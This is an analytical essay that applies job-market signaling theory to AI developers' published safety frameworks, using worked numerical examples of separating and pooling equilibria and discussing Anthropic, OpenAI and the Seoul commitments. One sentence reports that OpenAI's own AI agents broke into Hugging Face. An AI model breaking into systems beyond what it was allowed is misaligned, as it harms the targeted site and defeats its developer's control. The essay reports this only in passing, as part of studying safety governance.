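# Do published safety frameworks still tell AI developers apart? Signaling, pooling and outside ratings

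## What safety frameworks are and what readers try to learn from them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At the end of 2023 only a couple of companies had one, and a reader could treat having one as some evidence that a developer took severe risks seriously. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. California law now requires large developers to publish one. If every leading developer has a safety framework, what can a reader learn from the fact that a particular developer has one?

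### What a framework contains

*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson), a survey from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a framework into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. The developer starts by choosing risk areas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks cover models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that could carry out serious cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. A few also cover unlawful discrimination or child sexual exploitation. In 2025, several developers added sections on manipulation and on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

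Within each area, the developer describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new protections. It then tests its models, usually before release and often during training, to see whether any is near that level. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get the released model to do. Most frameworks also include some form of pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the stated safeguards are not in place.

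The governance part, which can run to many pages, covers who in the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which outsiders can see the evidence, and how the company may amend the document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has chapters on security, model reporting, input from outside experts, the allocation of responsibility and how the framework is changed. OpenAI (2026) published this second document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European requirements, and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

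In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, one threshold covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For models at that level, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), controls on trusted users exempt from the screening, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures. The policy also recommends that all developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their models' weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee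 it, because attackers adapt.

Developers sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. At the lower High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and its other safeguards only before release. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

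In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already revising the Preparedness Framework, the text behind that decision. The month before, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A reader who wants to hold a developer to its framework has to keep track of which version applies.

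Anthropic's pause commitment has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by recalling "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide part unilaterally. Its reason is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

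The pause commitment puts more money at stake than any other part of a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews work by Schuett, who argued that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially, and that they therefore need internal auditors.

### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Google DeepMind published a third before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

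One person who developed the idea with METR writes in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they originally hoped mainly to create pressure inside the companies, rather than to inform outsiders. The hope was that a developer whose own policy declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would work very hard to have those protections ready. This could work without ironclad promises, as long as the company would find falling short embarrassing. But that embarrassment requires someone, perhaps on the company's own staff, to have read the policy and noticed the shortfall, so even the internal purpose depended on readers.

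Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or the Seoul commitments. They included the three companies that already had frameworks, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

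The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they had arrived at those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They would also describe how they planned to keep risks within the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to assign people and resources to these commitments and to be open with the public about how they carried them out.

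The text leaves most of the judgment to the companies. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may go ahead with a model if it judges that the remaining risk is below those thresholds, and the text sets no penalty for a generous self-assessment. Companies promise to be open, but they may withhold some sensitive commercial information. They promise only to explain how outsiders take part in scrutiny, "if at all", so a developer that involves no outsiders and says so has kept its promise. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

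A company could sign this text whether it meant every word or intended to change very little. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not produced a safety framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

### Who reads frameworks, and why they care

Most people who read a safety framework, or read about one, do so because they must make a decision that depends on how the developer will behave later.

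Recruits are the simplest case. A researcher who cares about severe risks and has offers from two developers would choose the one that will keep spending on safety when a launch is late, perhaps even if it offered a lower salary. But she cannot easily tell from the outside which one that is.

It is less clear whether customers prefer a committed developer. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus warned that dangerous abilities might be discovered only after release and force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). A bank that has built a service on such a model would pay more for a committed developer because it wants problems found before release. But a committed developer is also more likely to withdraw a model once a problem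 appears, so a bank that cares mainly about continuity might not want one.

Investors face the same tension with larger sums. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports one of them, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to all of them. An investor who could identify the committed developers would expect fewer accidents from them but would also deduct the cost of their safeguards and delays. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

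This gives a developer reason to present itself differently to different people. A reputation for expensive caution is worth more with a safety researcher than with a shareholder who wants growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. That is one critic's reading, and the founders' letter in the same filing describes Anthropic as founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

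If legislators knew which developers were committed, they could save effort by leaving those developers largely to their own rules and sending inspectors to the others. Without that knowledge, they have to write one set of duties for everybody. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for roughly such a set, with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees.

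Rival developers may have the most to gain from reading these frameworks. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security, and Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer that slows down loses less ground if the others slow down too, and Anthropic's policy includes commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company in that position needs to know which competitors mean what they publish. If it guesses wrong, it either loses ground for nothing or keeps racing against companies that would have been willing to stop.

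### Type, signal, prior and posterior

All these readers want to know what a developer would do if safety required large sacrifices and nobody were watching. Economists call a hidden characteristic like this a *type*. In the simplest version there are two types: committed developers, who would make real sacrifices for safety even when unobserved, and less committed developers, who would not. The sacrifices can be large. Anthropic's six weeks are one example, and another is OpenAI's new monitoring, which by Constantin's account adds about 20% to the computing bill for the work it covers. But both companies announced these measures, and an announced sacrifice may bring good publicity, so neither case shows what the company would have done in private.

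Readers cannot see a developer's type, so they look for a *signal*, a visible act from which they can infer it. Publishing a framework is one signal. Postponing a model or letting in outside evaluators would be others. A signal need not be deliberate or honest.

How much a reader learns from a signal depends on what she believed beforehand. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to a developer being committed before she sees the signal, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives to it afterwards. As an invented example, suppose she thinks that 40 out of every 100 developers are committed, and that 90% of committed developers publish a framework, compared with 30% of the less committed. Then 36 committed and 18 less committed developers publish. When she learns that a certain developer has published, her probability that it is committed rises from 40% to 36/54, or about 67%. It rises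 only because committed developers publish more often. If both groups published at the same rate, it would stay at 40%.

Real companies differ in their degree of commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft for a federal AI law, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including very aggressive filtering of biological content, the delay of a model named Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included enormous purchases of computing power, heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, and the end of the unilateral pause commitment. Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were substantial sacrifices but doubts that all of them were free choices. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may be willing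 to accept a delay of six weeks but not a year.

A developer's willingness to make sacrifices for safety also differs from one risk area to another. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally, yet Amodei could cite the same company's biological filters as a sacrifice. Filtering biology questions inconveniences some customers, while restrictions on internal use slow down the developer's own researchers, and a company can be willing to accept one and not the other. Some developers do not address certain risks at all. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as the capabilities it will initially monitor, while Google DeepMind also covers manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Dividing developers into two types ignores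 these differences, so it works best when the reader asks whether a developer would make a particular sacrifice in a particular risk area.

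## When publishing a framework separates committed developers from others

An employer hiring a stranger has much the same problem as someone reading a safety framework. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined workers who produce either 1 or 2 units of value, and an employer who can see their education but not their productivity. Education in his example teaches nothing useful, and y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y\* units of education are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. A less productive worker would earn 1 more by reaching y\*, so he doesn't bother if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker has half the cost, so he gets the education as long as y\* is below 2. For any y\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education,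 and each hire confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which the types act differently, so the act reveals the type.

### The same model with AI developers

AI developers take the place of the workers, and framework strength, s, takes the place of education. Strength means how much the framework would constrain a developer that followed it. The wage becomes whatever a developer gains when readers think it is committed, such as better recruits or lighter regulation.

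In this illustrative example, a developer's reward is 10 times readers' posterior probability that it is committed, so it gets 10 if they are certain it is committed and 0 if they are certain it is not. The prior probability is 0.4. Each unit of framework strength reduces a committed developer's payoff by 1 and a less committed developer's by 3. Readers believe that a developer is committed if its framework has strength of at least s, and that it is not committed otherwise.

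A less committed developer gets 10 − 3s if it publishes a framework of strength s and 0 if it publishes nothing, so it gains nothing by imitating when s is at least 3.33. A committed developer gets 10 − s, so it publishes as long as s is at most 10.

| Strength readers require | Committed developer's net gain | Less committed developer's net gain from imitating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | Both would publish, so the readers' belief is wrong |
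| 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 | Only the committed publish |
| 6 | 4 | −8 | Only the committed publish |
| 10 | 0 | −20 | The committed just break even |
| 12 | −2 | −26 | Nobody publishes |

(At exactly 3.33 the less committed developer is indifferent, and the table assumes it stays out.)

The lowest strength that separates the two types is 3.33, which leaves the committed developer with 6.67. Anything higher is wasted effort for the developer, because readers are already certain. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work that won Spence a share of the Nobel prize, reports an argument by the economist Riley for expecting this lowest level. Suppose readers require a strength of 6. A recruit who works out that a less committed developer wouldn't publish even at 4 can safely join a developer at 4. Once enough readers reason like this, committed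 developers stop offering 6, and the requirement falls towards 3.33. But the argument assumes that readers know roughly how much each type gives up to reach a given strength. A recruit comparing two frameworks doesn't have those figures, and if she sets her requirement at 2, both types will meet it.

The prior of 0.4 doesn't affect which strengths separate, but it does affect whether committed developers benefit from signaling. If no developer could signal, readers would stay at 0.4 and every developer would get 4. The weakest separating framework leaves a committed developer 2.67 better off than that and a less committed one 4 worse off. If readers required a strength above 6, even committed developers would be better off without frameworks. Spence found that productive workers can gain from signaling only if there are few enough of them. With these numbers, committed developers gain only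 if they make up less than two thirds of the total, because above that share readers would already think well enough of every developer without a signal.

### Why a costly document is not enough

The example works because added strength burdens the less committed developer more, which economists call the *single-crossing condition*. A committed developer needs one more unit of reward to accept one more unit of strength, while a less committed developer needs three. On a graph with strength on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, a line through the combinations a developer finds equally good is steeper for the less committed type. A line for one type can cross a line for the other only once, and to the right of the crossing there are combinations that the committed developer would accept and the less committed one would refuse.

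Suppose that a framework costs any developer 5 to produce, in lawyers, consultants and staff time. Both types would pay 5 for a reward of 10, and neither would pay 12. Only at a cost of exactly 10, where both are indifferent, could one type publish and the other not. Spence calls a difference in costs between types his critical assumption, because without it everyone "will invest in the signal in exactly the same way". A framework's length and its list of expert reviewers may therefore reflect the developer's budget rather than its commitment.

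A difference in signaling costs is also not always enough to separate committed developers from others. In Spence's example, education comes only in lumps of one or three units, where one unit is too easy to imitate and three are more than anyone would find worthwhile. Frameworks could have this problem because a pause commitment is hard to make in small amounts. If a framework had a strength of 2 without a pause commitment and 12 with one, less committed developers would copy the weaker text and committed developers would not publish the stronger one.

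The example also gives both types the same reward, which makes separation easier. A developer that plans to cut corners may gain more from a good reputation, for instance because inspectors would otherwise look at it closely. If the less committed type's reward were 30 instead of 10, it would imitate frameworks up to a strength of 10, and the committed developer would have nothing left of its own reward after setting itself apart.

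### Where a difference in costs could come from

A committed developer would do some of what a framework promises even without publishing one. Suppose a certain level of security costs any company 3 units, but a committed developer would have spent 2 of that anyway. Promising that level of security adds only 1 to its spending, while a developer that would have spent nothing pays the full 3. The same holds for delay. If tests suggest that a model is dangerous, a committed developer would hold it back with or without a framework, so it gives up little by promising to. A less committed developer would have launched the model, so it has to give up the launch to keep the same promise.

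*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how governments and companies can make their intentions credible, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or monetary penalty if the sender backs down. In Spence's setting, by contrast, the worker pays for his education before anyone hires him. A developer that never backs down loses almost nothing from a penalty for backing down, so such a penalty could separate committed developers from others very well. But a less committed developer can now also publish a strong framework and then break it.

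Whether publishing a framework separates committed developers from others depends on the expected penalty for breaking it. Suppose a less committed developer gains 10 by publishing a framework and loses 20 if caught breaking it, and the chance of being caught is 30%. Its expected loss is 6, so it still comes out 4 ahead on average. Strengthening the text doesn't change this, because the developer doesn't intend to follow it. Only a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection would help. At a 50% chance of being caught, the expected loss rises to 10 and cancels the gain.

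CSET lists four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- *Tying hands* means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test models, so that going back on it is embarrassing.
- *Sunk costs* are costs priced in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, as with continued verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* are paid up front but can be recovered over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

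The text of a framework is mostly a tying-hands signal, meaning that the developer bears a cost only if it breaks its promise. The security team already hired to carry out the framework is a sunk cost, and repeated testing is an installment cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of credibility in international relations, tested these three mechanisms and a fourth in experiments and found that most of them made a sender more credible only when the costs were high. A published framework may therefore add little credibility if the developer risks only mild embarrassment by breaking it.

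Timing weakens the signal further. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A developer agrees to delay a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and until then it carries on. This is sensible policy, but a developer can gain the reputational benefit now and face the largest sacrifice years later, when its views or management may have changed.

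### When the developer can rewrite the text

By then the developer may also have changed the framework. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 provided for updates. Developers need to be able to make them, because nobody in 2023 could have written suitable thresholds for the models of 2026. But this also lets a developer remove a promise shortly before having to keep it.

Suppose developers can revise their frameworks freely without harming their reputations. Either type can then drop a safeguard once it becomes expensive, so a stronger framework costs only the effort of drafting and explaining it, say 0.5 per unit of strength for both types. Both would be willing to publish frameworks up to s = 20, so no value of s separates them. If the committed developer felt bound by its word and kept its safeguards anyway, it would pay 1 per unit while its imitator paid 0.5, and the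 strongest frameworks could then come from the developers least likely to follow them.

In practice, developers can revise their frameworks, but with some difficulty. Let p be the chance that an expensive promise falls due before a less committed developer can get out of it. That developer's expected cost is then 3p per unit of strength, and it imitates until the strength s reaches 10/(3p). A committed developer that keeps its text will accept a strength of at most 10, so separation is possible only if p is at least one third. At p = 0.5 the required strength is 6.67, which leaves the committed developer 3.33, less than the 4 it would have if nobody could signal. As p falls, a framework can therefore stop being worthwhile as a signal for the committed developer well before it stops separating the two types of developer.

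In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses *fakeability* to mean how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for. She argues that explicit statements of commitment "do not and cannot on their own" signal ethical intent, and that they do so only where the companies that make them reliably behave accordingly. She also warns that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success. The upper limit of 10 in the worked example represents this constraint. If rivals are close behind, the limit could be much lower, even below the strength needed to deter imitators.

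Imitation gets easier if a company can buy what it would otherwise have to do itself. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, their submissions can still reveal every worker's type, but the purchases of less able workers raise the amount that abler workers must submit, unless AI output is very cheap. If workers can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on their effort. A developer can similarly hire outsiders to draft its framework and set up its tests. If this lowered the less committed developer's cost from 3 to 2 per unit, the lowest strength that separates the two developers would rise from 3.33 to 5, and the committed developer would bear the cost of the increase.

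A strong framework burdens committed and uncommitted developers differently only if something holds them to what they publish. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) lists institutions, formal contracts and reputation among the things that can commit a sender in advance. For a framework, the institution could be a law like California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A contract could let a customer leave if the developer weakened its safeguards. Reputation should also matter more for AI developers than for the workers in Spence's model. Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signaling, and that the cost of education keeps their signals reliable instead. A leading AI developer releases several models a year to many of the same people. If it weakens one promise, it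 can expect those who notice to trust the next one less.

### Did the first adopters separate themselves?

If publishing a framework ever separated committed developers from others, it probably did so before the Seoul summit, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. No law required them to, and Anthropic went first, with no rival's framework to match. Its policy also included a pause commitment, which a less committed developer should have been most reluctant to make.

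Publishing a framework could signal Anthropic's commitment even if Anthropic wasn't trying to signal anything. One of the people who developed these policies hoped mainly for pressure inside the companies, but intent doesn't matter much in the model. As Spence points out, a student need not think of himself as signaling when he gets an education, and employers can still learn from it. The signal depends on whether less committed developers would have found the same act too burdensome.

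There are reasons to doubt that early publication separated committed developers from others. The most demanding promises applied only in the future, and the developers could change them. Anthropic eventually withdrew its unilateral pause commitment, so withdrawal was possible whatever the company intended in 2023. Nine more companies had also published frameworks by December 2025. If a framework had been too burdensome for them in early 2024, then either the reward for publishing has risen since or the required strength has fallen. Alternatively, they may just not have got round to it. The early adopters also differed from the rest in several other ways.

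Size is the easiest to check. Spence separates *signals*, which a sender can change, from *indices*, such as age, which it can't, and a company's size is close to an index in the short run. A large company has more staff to write policies and more critics to satisfy. But Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all far larger than Anthropic and had no framework when they arrived in Seoul, so size alone explains little. It could still affect how strong a framework readers require. Spence showed that employers may come to require different amounts of education from two visible groups whose members are equally able. Readers might likewise accept a strength of 4 from a start-up founded to work on safety and require 9 from an advertising company. A committed developer inside the advertising company would then have a net benefit of 1, compared with 6 for the start-up, and a small extra cost could lead it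 not to publish.

Legal exposure could have encouraged companies to publish or discouraged them. A developer with many users might want a written record of the care it took, in case someone sues. But its lawyers might also tell it not to publish promises that a plaintiff could quote. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all had a great deal of exposure, and of the three, only Google published.

A stronger rival explanation is policy influence. Governments were deciding in 2023 how to regulate AI, and a company with a working framework could offer it as the model. The Seoul commitments did adopt much of the early frameworks' design. Both types of developer would want this, committed ones to raise standards and others to head off stricter rules. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, accuses Anthropic of lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California, and for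 fines only after a catastrophe. If that is right, it counts somewhat against the separating explanation, because penalties for breaking a framework fall mainly on imitators, and a committed developer that wanted to stand out should welcome them. But ControlAI compiled *Artificial Guarantees* to embarrass the companies, and a committed developer could object to a particular bill because it feared mistaken penalties. By 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory risk assessments and independent testing.

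The hardest explanation to rule out is that these companies were the first to need a policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* says that ARC Evals, the group that became METR, helped Anthropic write its policy and had already tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before release. So outsiders already thought the first two companies to publish had models worth checking for dangerous abilities. A developer whose models are a year or two behind can wait to see what the leaders write, however much it cares about safety.

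Separating need from commitment would require comparing developers that had equally capable models but differed in whether they published a framework. Hardly any such pairs existed. Meta is perhaps the closest comparison, since it was training large models and had no framework. But Meta also released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, and frameworks typically require a developer to protect its weights from theft. A typical framework would therefore have been harder for Meta to adopt than for OpenAI, even if the two companies had cared equally about severe risks. Publication may well have separated developers in early 2024, but partly by business model. Spence allowed for something like this when he noted that the cost of a signal can be correlated with one ability and not with another.

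The invented example in which publication raised the probability of commitment from 40% to 67% assumed that 30% of less committed developers publish. If the need for a policy leads 70% of less committed developers at the frontier to publish, the probability rises only to 46%. About 46% seems more reasonable for the early adopters as a group, with a somewhat higher probability for Anthropic because it published before anyone expected it to.

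Anthropic had by then done something harder to imitate. *Decoding Intentions* recounts that the company held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability, giving up possible revenue to avoid speeding up the AI race. It could not recover any lost revenue by later revising a document. Readers who already thought Anthropic more committed to safety because of the delay had less to learn from the policy it published in September 2023.

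## When everyone publishes and readers learn nothing about the publisher

In the worked example, readers could tell committed developers from the rest by requiring a framework of strength 3.33. Suppose they instead count any document of strength 0.5 as "having a framework" and assume that a developer that publishes nothing is not committed. Such a document might be a few pages that list some risks and promise to test for them. The prior of 0.4, the reward of 10 times the posterior, and the costs of 1 and 3 per unit of strength are unchanged.

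If all developers publish the minimal document, a reader who sees one learns nothing about its developer. Her posterior stays at 0.4, and every developer gets a reward of 4. Producing the document uses up 0.5 of that reward for committed developers, leaving 3.5, and 1.5 for less committed developers, leaving 2.5. They all publish because a silent developer would get 0, and none writes a stronger framework, provided readers give no extra credit for one. Economists call this a *pooling equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which all types act alike, so the act reveals nothing about type. If there were no frameworks, every developer would get 4, so pooling leaves all of them worse off.

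*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the theory, describes a general way to construct such pools. All types send the same signal, readers who see it act on their prior, and readers who see anything else assume the worst about the sender. The pool holds if the least attractive type prefers the common signal to the least demanding alternative. In the example, a less committed developer stays in the pool as long as 4 − 3s is at least 0, so the common document could have any strength up to 1.33, and the theory gives no reason to expect 0.5 in particular. Readers might settle on whatever the first adopters wrote, or on the minimum set by a summit declaration.

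The pool also depends on what readers would infer if a developer stayed silent. A less committed developer keeps 2.5 by publishing, so it would rather stay silent if readers thought a silent developer had more than a 25% chance of being committed. But when every developer publishes, readers never see a silent one and can't test that belief. They might assume that a company without a framework doesn't care about severe risks, when in fact it has weak models and little to assess.

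No published work appears to apply a pooling model to safety frameworks, so doing so here is an inference from the general theory. Rosenstock comes closest, arguing that words alone cannot signal ethical intent. She illustrates easily faked signals with poisonous frogs, whose bright colours warn predators away. Harmless frogs that copy the colours get the same protection and weaken the warning for all. But she does not work out how many imitators a signal can have before it stops working.

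*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can promise each other to act safely. Some "dishonest" players promise and then take risks anyway. Either the player they cheated or an outside institution sanctions them, which slows their development. Players who never promised face no sanction for taking the same risks. The model is about punishment and doesn't address what an onlooker should infer from a promise.

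### When only some developers imitate

If readers now require a strength of 2, complete pooling is impossible because a less committed developer would give up 6 for a reward of 4. Complete separation is also impossible, because if only committed developers published, the reward would be 10 and an imitator would come out 4 ahead. The result is *partial pooling*, in which some less committed developers imitate and others do not, so publishing a framework of this strength is weak evidence of commitment.

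A less committed developer is indifferent between imitating and staying silent when the reward is 6, which requires readers to put the probability that a publisher is committed at 0.6. If 400 of 1,000 developers are committed and all 400 publish, a probability of 0.6 implies about 667 publishers in total. About 267 of the 600 less committed developers, or 44%, must therefore publish too.

| Share of less committed developers that publish | Posterior after seeing a framework | Imitator's net gain | Committed developer's net gain |
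|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 | 8 |
| 25% | 73% | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 44% | 60% | 0 | 4 |
| 75% | 47% | −1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 40% | −2 | 2 |

When the share of imitators is below 44%, developers gain by imitating, so more of them start. Above 44%, some imitators lose by it and stop. Committed developers get half of what they would have had without imitators, although they have done nothing differently.

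In this outcome, silence is much stronger evidence than publication. A published framework raises the probability that a developer is committed from 40% to 60%, while a missing one lowers it to zero, because only less committed developers stay silent. Real companies have other reasons for silence, so theirs would be weaker evidence.

Requiring a little more of everyone can also hurt the committed developer. Its payoff falls from 3.5 at a required strength of 0.5 to 2.67 at 1.33, because every less committed developer still publishes up to that point. Above 1.33, imitators begin to drop out and the committed developer's payoff rises again, to 4 at a strength of 2 and 6.67 at 3.33. A committed developer choosing a standard for the whole industry might therefore prefer a very weak one to a moderately weak one.

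### Why a strong framework should break the pool

In the complete pool, readers give no extra credit for a strong framework. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), the economists Cho and Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion*, a test of whether such beliefs are reasonable. Under this test, readers who see an unexpected signal should rule out any type that could not gain by sending it, even if everyone drew the most flattering conclusion.

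For the pool at a strength of 0.5, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. A less committed developer keeps 2.5 in the pool. With a stronger framework, the most it could get is 10 − 3s, which is less than 2.5 if s is above 2.5.
2. A committed developer keeps 3.5 in the pool. With a stronger framework it could get 10 − s, which is more than 3.5 if s is below 6.5.
3. Between 2.5 and 6.5, then, only a committed developer could gain. A reader who sees a framework of strength 4 should conclude that its author is committed.
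4. If readers reason this way, a committed developer that publishes at 4 gets 6 instead of 3.5. It leaves the pool, and the pool breaks.

*Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course on game theory, presents the argument as an imaginary speech in which the sender tells readers to believe its signal because the other type would have had no reason to send it. The same argument rules out the partial pool at a strength of 2, because frameworks between 3.33 and 6 would benefit only committed developers. With two types, the only outcome that passes this test is the separating one with the lowest framework strength, 3.33.

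Wolitzky also reports the Stiglitz critique, which objects that if senders can make such speeches, the model should include them and what readers infer from them. In the example, suppose committed developers move to a strength of 2.6 and readers believe them. Readers will now conclude that anyone still publishing the minimal document is less committed, so a less committed developer can no longer get 2.5 by publishing it. It would gain 2.2 by imitating at 2.6. Committed developers must then go up to 3.33 to prevent imitation, which leaves them with 6.67. That is still more than the 3.5 they had in the pool, so the pool still breaks in this example.

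If readers already trusted most developers, a committed developer would not gain from breaking the pool. With a prior of 0.8, it gets a payoff of 7.5 in the pool. The intuitive criterion still rules this pool out, because frameworks between 1.17 and 2.5 would benefit only committed developers. But once imitators follow, the committed developer's payoff falls to 6.67. It does better in the pool whenever the prior is above about 0.72. Sobel likewise notes that, with two types, pooling may be more plausible when the lower type is very rare. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes a different test, partly to avoid selecting separation where it makes no sense.

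The argument also weakens with three or more types, as Wolitzky points out. For example, there might also be a moderately committed type, which gives up 2 per unit of strength and would get a reward of 5 if readers recognised it. Fully committed developers can set themselves apart at a strength of 4.25. If moderate and less committed developers are equally common and share the minimal document, each gets 2.5. To prove that it is not less committed, a moderate developer needs a strength above 3, which a less committed one would refuse even for the full reward of 10. The moderate developer would then give up more than 6, and the only reward it can count on is 5, so it stays in the pool.

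A stricter test by Banks and Sobel would rule out even this pool. Under that test, readers attribute an unexpected framework to whichever type would publish it for the smallest reward, so a text slightly stronger than the minimum would count as evidence of moderate commitment. But readers would need to know fairly precisely how burdensome each type would find a framework, and a recruit comparing two companies doesn't know that. Since real developers differ by degrees, it may be more realistic to expect one or two to stand apart while the rest pool.

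A committed developer can distinguish itself from the pool by publishing a stronger framework only if readers recognise that it is stronger, adopting it would be a greater burden for an imitator than for the committed developer, and somebody rewards the difference. Evidence on real frameworks therefore needs to cover all three conditions.

### Can readers tell a strong text from a weak one?

Suppose readers can recognise differences in framework strength only up to some level. If that level is 0.5, they see only whether a developer has a document. A committed developer that writes a framework of strength 4 gives up 4 units of payoff and gets the same reward as everyone else. If the level is 2, committed developers write frameworks of strength 2, and so do 44% of the others. A committed developer cannot break this partial pool by pointing to a stronger framework, because readers could not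 tell that it was stronger. Sobel describes the general case, in which the higher types pool at the maximum signal when no stronger signal is available. Committed developers separate completely from the others only if readers can recognise a strength of at least 3.33.

In May 2024, the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. According to the post, people mostly just noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. Yet it described the three companies as having made different promises about a model that reached a threshold. Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place or pause until it did, OpenAI would add safeguards it had not yet specified and pause as a last resort, and Google would make a plan. The post warned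 that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework. This was one person's impression from before most companies had published frameworks, and outside raters have since tried to make it easier to see how strong each framework is.

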